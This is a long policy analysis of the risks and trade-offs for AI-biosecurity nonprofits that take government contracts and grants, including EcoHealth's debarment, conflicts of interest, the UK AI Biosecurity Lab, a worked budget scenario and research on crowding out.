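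| It failed to report promptly that an altered virus grew much faster in mice than the terms allowed | It had reported the results, and the measurements did not show that the virus really grew faster |
| It could not produce the Wuhan institute's laboratory notebooks | NIH asked for them after the relationship had broken down, and the institute would not cooperate |

NIH checked its system and found no sign that the system had locked EcoHealth out. Even if it had, EcoHealth should have found another way to send the report well within two years. The government's second point is harder for an outsider to judge, because it depends on how to interpret an experiment with very few mice. On the third point, EcoHealth may have been unable to get the notebooks by the time NIH asked for them, but a recipient is responsible for making sure its partners keep records that it can inspect.

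In January 2025, three days before Trump returned to office, the department debarred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years. Debarment usually lasts no more than three. EcoHealth had already dismissed Daszak, and it appears to have stopped operating later that year. Daszak went on to lead a new nonprofit.

None of this shows that EcoHealth's research caused the pandemic. NIH said the viruses in the experiments it funded were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have become it. The origin of the pandemic remains disputed.

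Having several government funders didn't protect EcoHealth, because suspension and debarment apply across the federal government. A suspension also takes effect before the organisation can answer the charges. SecureBio could hold contracts with NIST, DARPA and DTRA and still lose access to all three because of a problem with one. A foundation that loses confidence in a grantee can warn other donors, but it can't forbid them to fund it.

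Partners can also put an award at risk. A nonprofit that passes federal money to a laboratory abroad must be able to inspect that laboratory's records, even if relations between the two governments collapse. AI-biosecurity work could also suddenly become politically controversial. If someone used AI to help plan an attack, Congress might well ask who had written and paid for detailed tests of AI's ability to do so.

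But most AI evaluations are much less risky than EcoHealth's research. Writing virology questions does not create a new virus, and a benchmark does not require a partner laboratory in China. The comparison with EcoHealth is stronger for studies in which volunteers do laboratory work with help from an AI model, though these normally use harmless organisms. SecureBio also has private donors who could keep it going after a suspension, while EcoHealth largely lacked such donors.

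EcoHealth's grant termination in 2020 and its debarment in 2025 had different causes. NIH ended the grant after a political intervention, and its own department's auditors later found the decision improper. The debarment rested on specific failures to follow the terms of the grant. Good records might have prevented the debarment but would not have prevented the termination.

### How many nonprofits lost government money in 2025?

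About a third of American nonprofit service providers had their government funding disrupted in the first half of 2025, according to a nationally representative survey of 2,737 organisations. Two of the survey's researchers, Faulk and Kim, describe it in *1 in 3 US nonprofits that serve communities lost government funding*.

| Disruption | Share of nonprofits |
|---|---|
| Lost at least some government funding | 21% |
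| Had funding delayed, paused or frozen | 27% |
| Received an order to stop work | 6% |

Some organisations had more than one of these problems, so the shares add up to more than a third. Tomasko, Martin and colleagues explain in their Urban Institute report that the survey counted federal, state and local government money together because federal cuts can also reduce what states and cities have to spend. Levey reports in *Nonprofits Felt Fed Funding Cuts Before The Shutdown* that only 37% of the organisations received federal money directly, but federal money supplies more than a third of state governments' revenue on average.

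The results are only a rough guide to the risk for AI-biosecurity nonprofits. Most of the organisations surveyed run services such as food pantries, job training and emergency shelters. The survey also covers an unusually turbulent six months, and its three categories don't show why the money stopped. Delays were more common than losses, but a delay can be as dangerous as a loss for an organisation without reserves.

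Cuts on this scale also make it harder to replace the lost money. American nonprofits receive $240 billion or more in government grants each year, over twice what foundations give them, according to an Urban Institute report cited in Axios' *Nonprofits say they are in a crisis* (2026). When the government cuts many grants at once, thousands of organisations ask the same foundations for help. An AI-biosecurity nonprofit would do better than most because its usual donors care specifically about catastrophic risks, but those donors would hear from every other group in the field at the same time.

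### Philanthropists change their minds too

Foundations also change their priorities, often with less warning than government gives. In 2024 Good Ventures, the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, stopped funding several areas, including research on the welfare of invertebrates and of AI systems that might be conscious. The groups affected had not broken any rules. Coefficient Giving lost interest in pathogen detection less abruptly, but detection teams have no right to appeal that change either.

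The law usually gives a government contractor more protection than it gives a foundation's grantee. If the government ends the contract, the contractor gets a written notice, a year to claim its costs and a right to challenge the decision. A foundation may have to honour a firm promise in a signed agreement, but it rarely has to renew a grant or explain why it won't. Few nonprofits would sue a major donor anyway, since other donors would hear about it.

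Foundations tend to end funding more gently than government agencies do. Some give a departing grantee a final "exit grant", often worth about a year of support, to find new funders or close down properly. An agency that terminates an award pays for past work and certain unavoidable costs, but generally has no authority to pay a nonprofit to look for new funders.

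## Does government money change what a nonprofit studies and concludes?

Government money changes what a nonprofit studies, because agencies choose the projects they pay for. Its effect on what the nonprofit concludes is less clear. In a survey of academics who had worked for British government departments, most of those whom officials had asked to change their findings said they reached a compromise. But the reports were much more likely to support a policy if the department had helped set the research questions.

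### How a client can influence research

An agency has the most influence when it chooses the question, and it doesn't have to pressure the researchers to have this effect. The six kinds of work NIST wanted from suppliers all concerned what AI models can do, not the government's own biosecurity policies. A nonprofit might think that weak rules on DNA orders are the bigger danger, but its virologists can't study those rules while they are writing test questions for NIST. Foundations choose topics too, though an unrestricted grant leaves the choice to the nonprofit.

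An agency can also influence how findings are worded. Suppose a nonprofit writes in a draft that an AI model gave novices "substantial help" with a laboratory task, and an official suggests "some help" instead. The change may be fair, but a dozen similar changes can give readers a very different impression, especially if they are all in the summary.

Some criticism is never written down. A nonprofit that writes tests for NIST may notice a flaw in how NIST uses them. It can legally point out the flaw in public using its own money, but its director might prefer to raise it privately or say nothing. Such silence is hard to study because it leaves no record.

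The hope of more work strengthens all of these pressures. SecureBio's agreement with NIST guarantees no orders, so SecureBio has a constant reason to stay on good terms with the agency. A three-year contract like the European Commission's relieves some of this pressure, at least until the final year. A dominant foundation can create the same pressure.

### What British academics reported

The most direct evidence comes from *Evaluation under contract*, a 2014 study by the LSE GV314 Group, a team of staff and students at the London School of Economics. The group collected 215 reports that British government departments had commissioned since 2005 and interviewed 22 researchers. It then sent a questionnaire to 357 academics who had done this kind of work, and 204 (57%) replied.

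| Who set the research questions | Number of respondents | Share whose report supported the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The government | 80 | 50% |
| The government and the researchers together | 44 | 57% |
| The researchers | 43 | 23% |

Reports tended to be less supportive when researchers set their own questions (p < 0.001). Some respondents described how officials had shaped the study design. One said officials would not allow an experiment to include a comparison with a realistic control group. Another reported that officials had replaced the sample of case studies with one that favoured people sympathetic to the policy.

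A department may specify its questions closely when it already knows that a programme works, and ask for an open-ended study when it suspects trouble, so the figures do not prove that officials rigged the questions. The survey also recorded only whether a report supported the policy, without assessing whether the report was right.

Pressure at the drafting stage was common but had less visible effect. Officials asked 33% of respondents for one or two substantial changes to their findings, and 19% for more. Of the 89 academics who received such requests, 20% made the changes, 74% reached a compromise and 5% refused. About 52% of those who compromised produced a supportive report, compared with 46% of those who received no requests, but the difference was not significant.

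This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the survey would have missed cases where a harsh report became mild without becoming supportive. Officials probably ask for more changes when a draft is critical. Of the 13 academics who simply made the requested changes, only about two ended up with a supportive report, which fits the idea that their drafts were critical to begin with.

The researchers also looked for signs that academics learn to please their clients, reasoning that officials would leave experienced contractors alone if they trusted them to write favourable reports. Among academics with more than five government contracts, 84% did not complain of too much contact with officials, compared with 71% of those on their first contract. This difference wasn't significant either. The comparison is also a weak test of whether the hope of renewal influences academics, since officials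 may leave experienced contractors alone because they are competent.

The LSE GV314 Group concluded that academics can resist a good deal of pressure, but warned that they have an interest in appearing to resist it even when they don't. The main protections it identified are that academics' careers depend on their reputation for independence, and that many government departments have research managers who shield them from officials or ministers with a policy to defend.

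The survey covers people who were better placed to resist pressure than most staff at an AI-biosecurity nonprofit would be. Like a university, a nonprofit needs a reputation for independence, but a university lecturer who loses a government contract usually keeps a salary, while a nonprofit's virologist may lose their job. A small agency office may also not have a separate research manager.

### Does a fixed score protect a test?

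A benchmark leaves less room for persuasion than a policy report. If an AI model answers 60 out of 100 virology questions correctly, an official can't negotiate the score down to 50. The survey's findings about drafts therefore apply only weakly to benchmarks. Its finding about who sets the questions matters much more, because a score depends on choices that someone makes before the test begins:

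- which steps of a biological task the questions cover, and how hard they are
- which people the model competes against, and how much time they get
- how hard the testers try to get the model's best performance, for example by giving it tools or several attempts
- what score counts as dangerous

Human uplift studies are closer to the policy experiments in the survey, because they need a control group. If the control group can't search the web, the AI model will look more useful than it is.

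Drug trials can mislead even when their results are measured accurately. *Evidence-based policy or policy-based evidence?* (Vaganay 2014) cites consistent findings from clinical trials that treatments may look more effective than they are when the organisation behind the treatment sponsors the test. For instance, a sponsor can compare its new drug with too low a dose of a rival.

The direction of the bias is harder to predict in AI testing than when a department evaluates its own programme and usually wants good news. A ministry that is courting AI companies may prefer to hear that their models are safe, while a security agency that wants a bigger budget may prefer an alarming result. SaferAI's review of UK AISI's risk methods is the closest match to the British survey, because the institute's parent department was paying for a judgement on its own institute's work.

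A nonprofit can protect itself by recording its main choices about a test before running it, including the score it would consider dangerous. It should leave a dated copy with someone other than the client. This won't stop an agency from choosing a narrow question, but it makes later changes easier to spot.

### Work a contractor may not bid for

A contractor can also influence the government by shaping a purchase to suit itself. FAR's *Subpart 9.5* (2026), the part of the US procurement rules on organisational conflicts of interest, is meant to prevent this and applies to nonprofits as well as companies.

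An organisation that helps an agency write the description of work for a contract generally can't win that contract. The same rule applies if it provides material that leads "directly, predictably, and without delay" to such a description. The rule doesn't apply if the organisation is the only possible supplier, if it took part in developing and designing the product, or if more than one contractor helped with the description. The head of an agency can also waive the rule in writing.

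In one FAR example, a company plans a training programme for an agency's staff. If the agency puts that curriculum into its request for bids, the company can't win the contract to teach it. In the same way, a biosecurity nonprofit that accepts $50,000 to design a laboratory safety course could lose the chance to teach it for $1 million.

The exception for developers puts evaluators in a better position. SecureBio could probably design a new test for an agency and still sell that agency later versions. Answering a public request for advice, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security did in 2024, should also be safe, since many organisations reply and NIST writes its own specification.

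The EU has a similar rule. The Commission can reject a bidder that helped prepare the tender documents if there is no other way to keep the competition fair.

### Paid by the regulator and by the companies

SecureBio's AI team earns licence fees from AI companies and also works for the European Commission, which regulates them. A company that dislikes a test result could stop paying its fee, so the team has a reason to avoid embarrassing a customer. Staff who know the Commission's private test questions might also accidentally hint to a developer how to prepare for them.

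In a related case, where a contractor helps a regulator assess licence applications, the US Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) advises the regulator to bar that contractor from consulting for any applicant during the contract and for a reasonable time afterwards.

The Defense Department and two other agencies proposed a more detailed version in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025). They define "impaired objectivity" as an interest or incentive that might keep a contractor from giving the government impartial advice. One of their examples is a contractor that advises a regulator while working for a client that regulator oversees. They consider a conflict more likely if the same employees do both jobs.

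Congress had ordered these changes in a 2022 law, after an outcry over a consultancy that advised drug companies and their regulator at the same time, according to Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse*. The government later overhauled the procurement rules but left the proposal for a separate process, as Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27 and 45* explains, so the older rules still apply.

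The proposal lists several ways to deal with a conflict, and they would be sensible for European regulators too.

| Remedy | How it might work for an AI evaluator |
|---|---|
| Define the job so that it needs no subjective judgement | The evaluator supplies questions with an answer key, and officials interpret the scores |
| Ask more than one contractor for advice | A second organisation gives its own view of what level of risk is dangerous |
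| Give the sensitive part to a partner without the conflict | A partner with no income from AI companies writes the conclusions |
| Separate the staff | Different people work for the regulator and for the companies |
| Restrict later contracts for a fixed period | The evaluator agrees not to advise the tested companies for a year |
| Accept the remaining risk | The agency decides that the evaluator's expertise is worth it and supervises the work closely |

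Separating staff is difficult for a small organisation. SecureBio already keeps evaluation apart from detection, but splitting its evaluators into two teams would be much harder. Dividing the work among partners looks more practical, and the group that won the Commission's biological lot has enough members to do it.

The proposed US rules would exempt contracts up to the threshold for simplified purchases, which has been $350,000 since October 2025. SecureBio's $331,800 order from NIST would probably have fallen below it.

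A complete ban on evaluators working for both the government and AI companies would do more harm than good. Few people can write expert-level virology questions, and AI companies are among the main places where evaluators learn to test frontier models. NIST required its suppliers to have that experience. A regulator that refused to hire anyone who had worked for an AI company would get more independent advice, but possibly from people who didn't know how to do the tests. It would be better to require evaluators to disclose how much each company pays them.

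### What closeness to government buys

Working closely with government can also improve a nonprofit's conclusions. An outside evaluator usually tests the public version of a model, which may refuse to answer dangerous questions, and those refusals can make the results understate what the model knows. Government institutes often get models before their release, or with some safeguards removed. Officials can also tell a contractor which obstacles real attackers face, so the test covers those as well as the ones that interest virologists.

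Government clients can also act on the results. A developer may ignore a worrying score that SecureBio publishes on its own, but if the European Commission ordered the test, the Commission can use the score when deciding whether to demand changes to the model.

In the British survey, only 4% of respondents agreed that ministers are prepared to act on social research that contradicts their views, and 71% disagreed. Several respondents found civil servants more open to critical findings than ministers were. A nonprofit may therefore have more influence on technical decisions, such as how an institute tests a model, than on whether a minister supports a new law.

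### RAND and the US research centres

The US government formalises this close relationship through federally funded research and development centres, which outside organisations run to meet an agency's long-term needs. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counts 41 centres sponsored by 12 agencies. In fiscal year 2024 they carried out more than $31 billion of federally supported research.

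Some federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) are huge laboratories, such as Los Alamos. Others mainly produce studies and advice, which makes them more relevant to policy nonprofits. RAND, a large nonprofit research organisation, runs several of these, including the Arroyo Center for the Army, which DoD lists in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)*.

A centre gets unusual access to government data, staff and facilities. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest and may not compete with industry for most government work, according to *FFRDCs—A Primer* (2025), a guide by MITRE, another nonprofit that runs such centres. The limit on competing doesn't apply to the centre's parent organisation, so other parts of RAND can bid for contracts.

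Each contract lasts up to five years, and the agency can renew it after a review. Some relationships last for decades. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for example, has operated under the same contract since 1964. Long sponsorship is supposed to help a centre keep good staff and remain objective. An analyst who expects the centre to exist in ten years has less reason to worry that one critical study will affect the next order.

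But a centre also depends heavily on one client. At the Defense Department, the main sponsor must approve all of a centre's work before it goes on contract. The government therefore mostly chooses the questions, and the British survey found that this kind of influence had the strongest link with favourable results. In 2019 federal auditors found that all five of the department's study centres had conflict-of-interest policies that met the rules, but this doesn't show how often the centres tell their sponsors something unwelcome.

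The government also struggles to supervise the centres. GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022) reports that the Defense Department's central research office did not receive yearly information on how well the centres performed, and that sponsors must carry out a full review only once every five years. Companies complain that the centres take work the private sector could do and don't have to compete for it.

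A small AI-biosecurity nonprofit has little chance of becoming such a centre. An agency would first have to show that neither the government nor the private sector could meet the need equally well. Every year since 1993, Congress has barred the Defense Department from creating new ones. It also limits how many hours the existing centres may work for the department, and officials have said that demand far exceeds the limit.

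University groups have a slightly better option. The Defense Department has similar arrangements with 15 university centres, which have more freedom to compete for other work. Federal funding for these centres ranged from $355,000 to $963 million in fiscal year 2023, so a centre doesn't have to be large. But it needs a sponsor in the department and has to pass a rigorous selection process.

### When a minister redirected the Alan Turing Institute

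The Alan Turing Institute is a charity with its own board, and it had recently received £100 million in core government funding when Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, wrote to it in July 2025. He said it should put defence and national security at the centre of its work and suggested that it replace its leaders, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*.

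In his letter, Kyle acknowledged that the institute was independent but argued that its "current reliance on public funding" made it essential to get value for money. Holyrood's *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* reports that the change would narrow the institute's existing plans.

The following month, staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. The BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* reports that they warned the institute might collapse, because Kyle had threatened to withdraw its funding unless it prioritised defence. The chief executive then announced her departure. In Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down*, a computing professor doubted that an institute focused on defence could do much about society's most pressing problems.

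The Alan Turing Institute removed 78 projects from its portfolio, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. Kyle's intervention may not account for all of these removals, since the institute was already restructuring. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reports that by November 2026 an academic review had found the institute on the right track after a turbulent period.

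Kyle's argument was reasonable, since ministers have to answer for public money and may legitimately prefer defence to other uses of AI. There is also no sign that he told researchers what to conclude. But his letter shows how little an independent board can do when one funder pays for so much of the work. The trustees could have refused only by risking the money that paid their staff.

A biosecurity nonprofit might have gained from this change, because ministers count biological threats as a security issue. It could still have lost its work on natural outbreaks or on sharing health data. The next minister might have different priorities.

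### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

The AI Biosecurity Lab is a more ambitious attempt to combine independence with close ties to government. The Cabinet Office plans to make it an independent nonprofit with enough autonomy to move as fast as a leading technology company. It will begin by using AI to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

The October 2026 announcement did not name a director or a site, or say when the lab would open. As Stan points out, it also did not say how many years the £100 million of public money would cover. It would be £20 million a year over five years, or £10 million a year over ten.

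OpenAI will contribute £100 million in computing and model credits, and will provide access to its models. Anthropic will contribute up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will also work with the lab.

The government hasn't settled how independent the lab will be in practice. DSIT's *Deputy Director, AI Biosecurity Lab*, a job advertisement for the person who will set up the lab, describes it as a "government-adjacent non-profit". Over twelve months, the deputy director will have to settle the lab's legal form and relationship with government, recruit a chair and senior executives, and raise money.

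The lab will use classified information about threats, and the advertisement mentions agreements with government on security and on releasing the lab's results. Officials may therefore be able to delay or stop publication even without a seat on the board.

The lab will also depend on AI companies. This matters less for vaccine research than it would for testing the companies' models, which is mainly UK AISI's job. But the lab's remit includes biological risks that AI makes worse. If its scientists found that a partner's model made an attack easier, they would have to criticise a company whose tools they use every day. A public rule against partners withdrawing credits over a finding would help.

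### Will the lab fund other nonprofits or compete with them?

Neither the announcement nor the job advertisement mentions grants for existing nonprofits. The Cabinet Office lists public bodies, universities, industry and AI companies as the lab's future partners. It mentions the "third sector", a British term for charities and similar groups, only as a source of experts for the lab's scientific advisory committee. The lab could still pay nonprofits for work, but they have nothing to apply for yet.

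Competition for staff looks more certain. The lab needs scientists and engineers who understand both AI and biology, and there are few of them. It can offer them secret data, large amounts of computing and access to the best models, which a nonprofit with ten staff can't match. It may also pay more than the civil service. The job of setting up the lab pays £81,000 to £117,800, but an independent nonprofit would probably not have to follow government pay scales.

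The lab will also compete for donations. The Cabinet Office wants philanthropists to help pay for it, and DSIT expects the deputy director to be credible with "major philanthropic funders". This field has few such funders. If the lab won a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to give to biosecurity in 2026, it would receive at least $10 million, more than SecureBio's revenue in 2024.

Some of the lab's donors might not otherwise have given to biosecurity. A government project could attract a cautious foundation that would never fund a small evaluator, or a drug-company investor who cares mainly about vaccines. The lab may also train people who later move to nonprofits, but that would take years, and nonprofits could lose staff as soon as the lab starts hiring.

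How much competition a nonprofit faces will depend on what it does. SecureBio's detection team works on one of the lab's two initial tasks, so it faces more competition than policy groups or IBBIS, which works on DNA screening. Evaluators fall in between, because the deputy director will oversee red-teaming arrangements with AI companies. UK AISI may be a better source of work for them. It is due to receive £120 million in the same spending package, according to Stan, and it has paid outside organisations before.

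The government could reduce the competition by reserving part of the lab's budget for outside work. Ten percent of the lab's public money, spread over five years, would come to £2 million a year. The European Commission's biological contract is probably worth less than a third of that annually.

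## How much of a lost philanthropic budget can government money replace?

SecureBio's $331,800 task order from NIST, the only one on public record by May 2026, equals about 4.5% of its 2024 revenue and 7.8% of its expenses that year.

If the partners split the European Commission's biological lot equally, each share would add about €200,000 a year, or $230,000 at $1.15 to the euro. The two awards would then bring in roughly $562,000 in a year, about 13% of what SecureBio spent in 2024. That percentage is probably lower now, because SecureBio's expenses grew by 49% in 2024.

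Philanthropic grants to the same organisation have been much larger. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* records a grant of $3.43 million in February 2025, about ten times the NIST order. The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million for detection is about 52 times the NIST order.

Some government purchases are bigger than NIST's. In February 2025 a British government purchasing team announced a £950,000 contract for tests of AI models (DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial, *AISI ChemBio*, 2025). UK AISI wanted a supplier to write questions and grading guides, provide experts' scores for comparison and support its studies of biological uplift. The contract's title ends with "(Chem)", so most of the work may concern chemistry. A specialist nonprofit could pay several evaluators if it won such a contract.

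Detection has larger buyers in Europe, but they don't necessarily want a small research group. HaDEA (2025), a notice from the EU's health and digital agency, covers agreements to measure pathogens in wastewater, with a combined ceiling of €18.8 million. Price counts for 40% of a bidder's score, which favours laboratories that can process samples cheaply. The British government's *Biosecurity Frontiers* call, which closed in June 2026, offered up to £2 million for five to seven projects in detection, medical technology and protective equipment, which works out at £286,000 to £400,000 each.

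### A $4 million nonprofit loses its main funder

Suppose a US nonprofit spends $4 million a year on evaluation, detection, policy work and management. On 1 January it loses a funder that paid 60% of every part of the budget, so it needs to replace $2.4 million a year. The example rests on these assumptions:

- The funder leaves without a final grant, and the other donors keep giving $1.6 million a year.
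- The nonprofit is already registered as a supplier. It applies for a contract, a grant and a subcontract, wins all three and keeps them for at least two years.
- The awards pay for work it already does.
- The contract covers overhead at the nonprofit's true rate of 25% of direct costs. The grant and the subcontract cover 15%.
- The government pays for the contract and the grant in arrears, with the first payment two and a half months after work starts. The subcontractor waits a month longer because the lead organisation has to pass the money on.

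The contract is worth $400,000 a year, slightly more than SecureBio's NIST order. The grant is worth $460,000, well within the range DTRA offers. The subcontract is worth $230,000, close to an equal partner's share of the Commission's biological lot.

| Part of the budget | Annual cost | Lost | Public money in a full year | Still unfunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | $1,200,000 | $720,000 | $320,000 from the contract | $400,000 |
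| Detection | $1,200,000 | $720,000 | $400,000 from the grant | $320,000 |
| Policy research and advice | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 from the subcontract | $100,000 |
| Advocacy | $300,000 | $180,000 | $0 | $180,000 |
| Management | $800,000 | $480,000 | $170,000 in overhead from all three | $310,000 |
| Total | $4,000,000 | $2,400,000 | $1,090,000 | $1,310,000 |

Once all three awards are running, they replace about 45% of the lost money. They cover policy research well because the example assumes a regulator wants workshops and briefings like those in the Commission's tender. Without such a client, the subcontract would have to pay for something else.

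Government money replaces much less of the lost budget in the first year because it takes time to arrive. The subcontract starts soonest, because the lead organisation already has its award. The contract takes seven months, about as long as NIST took to place its first order with SecureBio, and the grant takes a year.

| Award | Work starts | First payment | Received by the end of the first year |
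|---|---|---|---|
| Subcontract | April | Mid-July | $115,000 |
| Contract | August | Mid-October | $100,000 |
| Grant | January of the second year | Mid-March of the second year | $0 |

The nonprofit receives $215,000 in the first year, about 9% of what it lost. By the end of the second year it has received $1.23 million, about a quarter of the $4.8 million the funder would have given by then.

The next table changes two of the assumptions, one at a time. In one version the grant application fails, which is quite likely because BARDA, for example, expects to fund only 5–10% of applicants to its simplified programme. In the other, every award starts six months later.

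| Version | Share of the loss replaced once the awards are running | Received in the first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 45% | $1.23 million (26% of the loss) |
| The grant application fails | 26% | $0.85 million (18%) |
| Every award starts six months later | 45% | $0.68 million (14%) |

A six-month delay costs the nonprofit more over the first two years than losing the grant, and would leave it with no government money in the first year. If the grant fails and the other two awards are late, the nonprofit receives $530,000 over the two years, or 11% of the philanthropic funding it lost.

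Even the original version makes favorable assumptions about government funding. A real client would want some work the nonprofit wasn't already doing, and the nonprofit would have to pay for its bids and for better accounting.

The remaining donors' money is much more valuable if the nonprofit can spend it freely. It could use $1.23 million of their $1.6 million to keep policy work, advocacy and management at full strength. That would leave $370,000 for science, on top of the $720,000 from the contract and the grant, so evaluation and detection would shrink by 55%. The nonprofit could protect its scientists by closing the policy team instead, but it would lose the work that government is least likely to rebuild. It could also cut management costs as it shrank, but probably by a smaller percentage than its overall budget, because three government awards need more administration than one large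 gift.

### Do government grants drive other donors away?

The example assumes that the other donors keep giving. Economists call it crowding out when public money for a charity reduces its private income. In the simplest theory, donors care only about how much the charity can spend. When their taxes start to support it, they cut their gifts by the same amount, so a $1,000 grant leaves the charity no better off.

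Donors may also enjoy giving or want to be seen giving, in which case they won't cut their gifts by the full amount of a government grant. A grant can even attract donors, or crowd them in, if they take it as evidence that the charity is good.

A charity may also respond to a grant by asking for fewer donations. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) tried to separate this effect from the donors' own response, using tax returns from 8,062 American charities between 1985 and 2002. Most of the charities provided social services, such as food, housing and help finding work.

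Events such as hurricanes bring a charity more government money and more donations at the same time, so simply comparing the two would be misleading. To isolate changes in grants that were unrelated to donors' feelings about a charity, Andreoni and Payne used the seniority of each state's members of Congress, which affects how much federal money the state receives. To estimate how much fundraising brings in, they used changes in charities' debts and building costs, which give managers a reason to raise more money.

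They estimated that each extra dollar of government grants reduced private donations by about 76 cents and fundraising spending by about 14 cents, and that each dollar spent on fundraising brought in about $5.64. An average charity with a new $1,000 grant would therefore spend $141 less on fundraising and lose nearly $800 in donations as a result. Donors' own response to the grant would add back about $41, leaving donations down $757 overall. Counting what it saved on fundraising, the charity would end up $384 better off.

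In the main estimate, reduced fundraising accounted for all of the crowding out. In Andreoni and Payne's other samples, it accounted for at least 72%. The total amount of crowding out is much less certain. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 134% of the grant, which is wide partly because seniority in Congress predicts grants only weakly. Leaving out one type of charity at a time gave estimates between 55% and 77%, while adding environmental or youth charities raised the estimates above 120%.

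Andreoni and Payne had already found a similar pattern in a smaller sample. A $1,000 increase in grants reduced fundraising by $265 at arts organisations and $54 at social service organisations, according to their paper *Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-raising?* (2003).

Research in other countries has given mixed results. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) reviews a study of more than 13,000 Canadian charities in which crowding out was close to 100%. Reduced fundraising explained 64% of it. People who gave directly gave more after a government grant, but income from events such as gala dinners fell. Grants also displaced some donations from other charities, mostly foundations.

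A British study of more than 5,000 applications for National Lottery grants of over £60,000 between 2002 and 2005 suggests the opposite. It compared charities that won grants with unsuccessful applicants that had similar scores from the review panel. Winners' total income rose, and the rise lasted well beyond the year of the award. Crowding in was strongest among charities with incomes below £1 million. Most applicants wanted to add a distinct new activity, which may attract new donors. A nonprofit that uses public money to keep existing staff might not see the same benefit.

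The answer depends heavily on the research method. *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), a meta-analysis, found that about two-thirds of earlier estimates showed crowding out and one-third crowding in. In experiments, an extra dollar of government support reduced donations by 64 cents on average, but in other data it was associated with a 6-cent increase. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, a research summary for policymakers, also concludes that large effects are rare outside the laboratory. *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, by de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, reviewed four kinds of theory and found that none explained the varied results well.

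One likely reason for the gap is that people in experiments know exactly how much the recipient already has, while most ordinary donors have little idea how much government money a charity receives. The main funders of AI-biosecurity nonprofits are more like the people in the experiments, since their staff read budgets and ask who else is paying. Once a government pays for a project, a funder that wants its money to do the most good has a reason to move it elsewhere. The nonprofit would lose that money, but the field could still gain if it went to another biosecurity group.

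The fundraising effect is probably weaker in this field. SecureBio reported no fundraising expenses in 2023 or 2024, according to Impala, and Andreoni and Payne excluded charities that never reported any. A director can still spend less time seeking donations after winning a contract, and the accounts might not show that change. But charities tend to stop raising money when they reach their target for the year, and a nonprofit with a $1.31 million budget shortfall is far from its target.

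If the American estimate applied to the $460,000 grant in the example, the nonprofit would lose about $348,000 in donations. The three awards would then replace about 31% of the lost funding instead of 45%. The estimate does not cover the contract, because Andreoni and Payne excluded payments for services under government contracts.

### Which protections would help?

Cash in the bank is the most useful protection. The nonprofit in the example loses $200,000 a month. A reserve of $1 million, or three months' spending, would run out at the end of May, about six weeks before the first government payment. To get through the first year without cuts, the nonprofit would need about $2.2 million, or six and a half months' spending.

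Many small organisations couldn't build such a reserve, especially if their donors pay only for specific projects. The consortium that IBBIS hosts to decide which DNA sequences are dangerous had enough money in 2026 to last until the end of that year, according to its appeal on Manifund. After that, it would have to slow down unless it raised more.

A nonprofit can also cap government's share of its income, for example at 30%. This limits its dependence on government while other funding is steady, but works badly when a major funder leaves. If the nonprofit had won the three awards while it still had its main funder, they would have made up about 21% of its income, but the same awards would make up about 41% after the funder left. To get back under the cap, the nonprofit would have to give up about $400,000 a year of public money while it was laying off staff. A sensible policy would treat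 exceeding the cap as a warning to look for new donors and give the nonprofit two or three years to get back under it.

Working for several governments is more promising. SecureBio has sold evaluations to the United States and the EU, and a change of US president doesn't end an EU contract. Working for several agencies of one government offers much less protection, as EcoHealth Alliance lost access to funding from all of them. In the example, a federal suspension could put $860,000 a year at risk if the contract and the grant both come from US agencies, or $400,000 if the grant comes from a British or European body. But the nonprofit would need to learn another set of accounting rules and might have to write separate private tests for each client.

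A separate advocacy organisation can protect the right to lobby, but its lobbying still needs funding. In the example, advocacy costs $300,000 a year, and the new organisation would also need its own board and accounts. An official who dislikes a campaign could still send the next order to another supplier. For a nonprofit that lobbies only a little, careful timesheets are probably enough.

Some organisations avoid this problem by not lobbying. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit that works on technology and security policy, accepts money from a broad range of sources but does not lobby or take positions on particular matters, according to its *Intellectual Independence Policy*. It also keeps control of the work from sponsored projects and turns down donors who try to influence its research or recommendations. This approach would suit an evaluator better than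 a group that exists to get a DNA screening law passed.

A policy like this also gives staff a good starting point for negotiating publication rights, because they can show it to an agency before anyone drafts a contract. SecureBio got such rights from a private donor, the OpenAI Foundation. Governments are less flexible when they are paying for confidential work, so a nonprofit that insisted on publishing everything would have to turn down work such as the Commission's private tests.

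A nonprofit's ability to hold out for good terms also depends on its reserves. An organisation a month from running out of money is likely to accept a bad publication clause. A board can reduce this risk by deciding which clauses it will refuse while the organisation still has enough money to turn down a grant or contract.

Philanthropists can solve the payment delay cheaply with bridge funding. When all three awards in the example are running, the government and the lead organisation owe the nonprofit about $200,000 at the end of each month. A donor could lend that sum without interest until the awards end, which would make $1.09 million a year of public funding usable. The $1.31 million gap would still need gifts. A departing funder could help most with a final grant of about a year's support, or $2.4 million, which would cover the whole shortfall in the first year.

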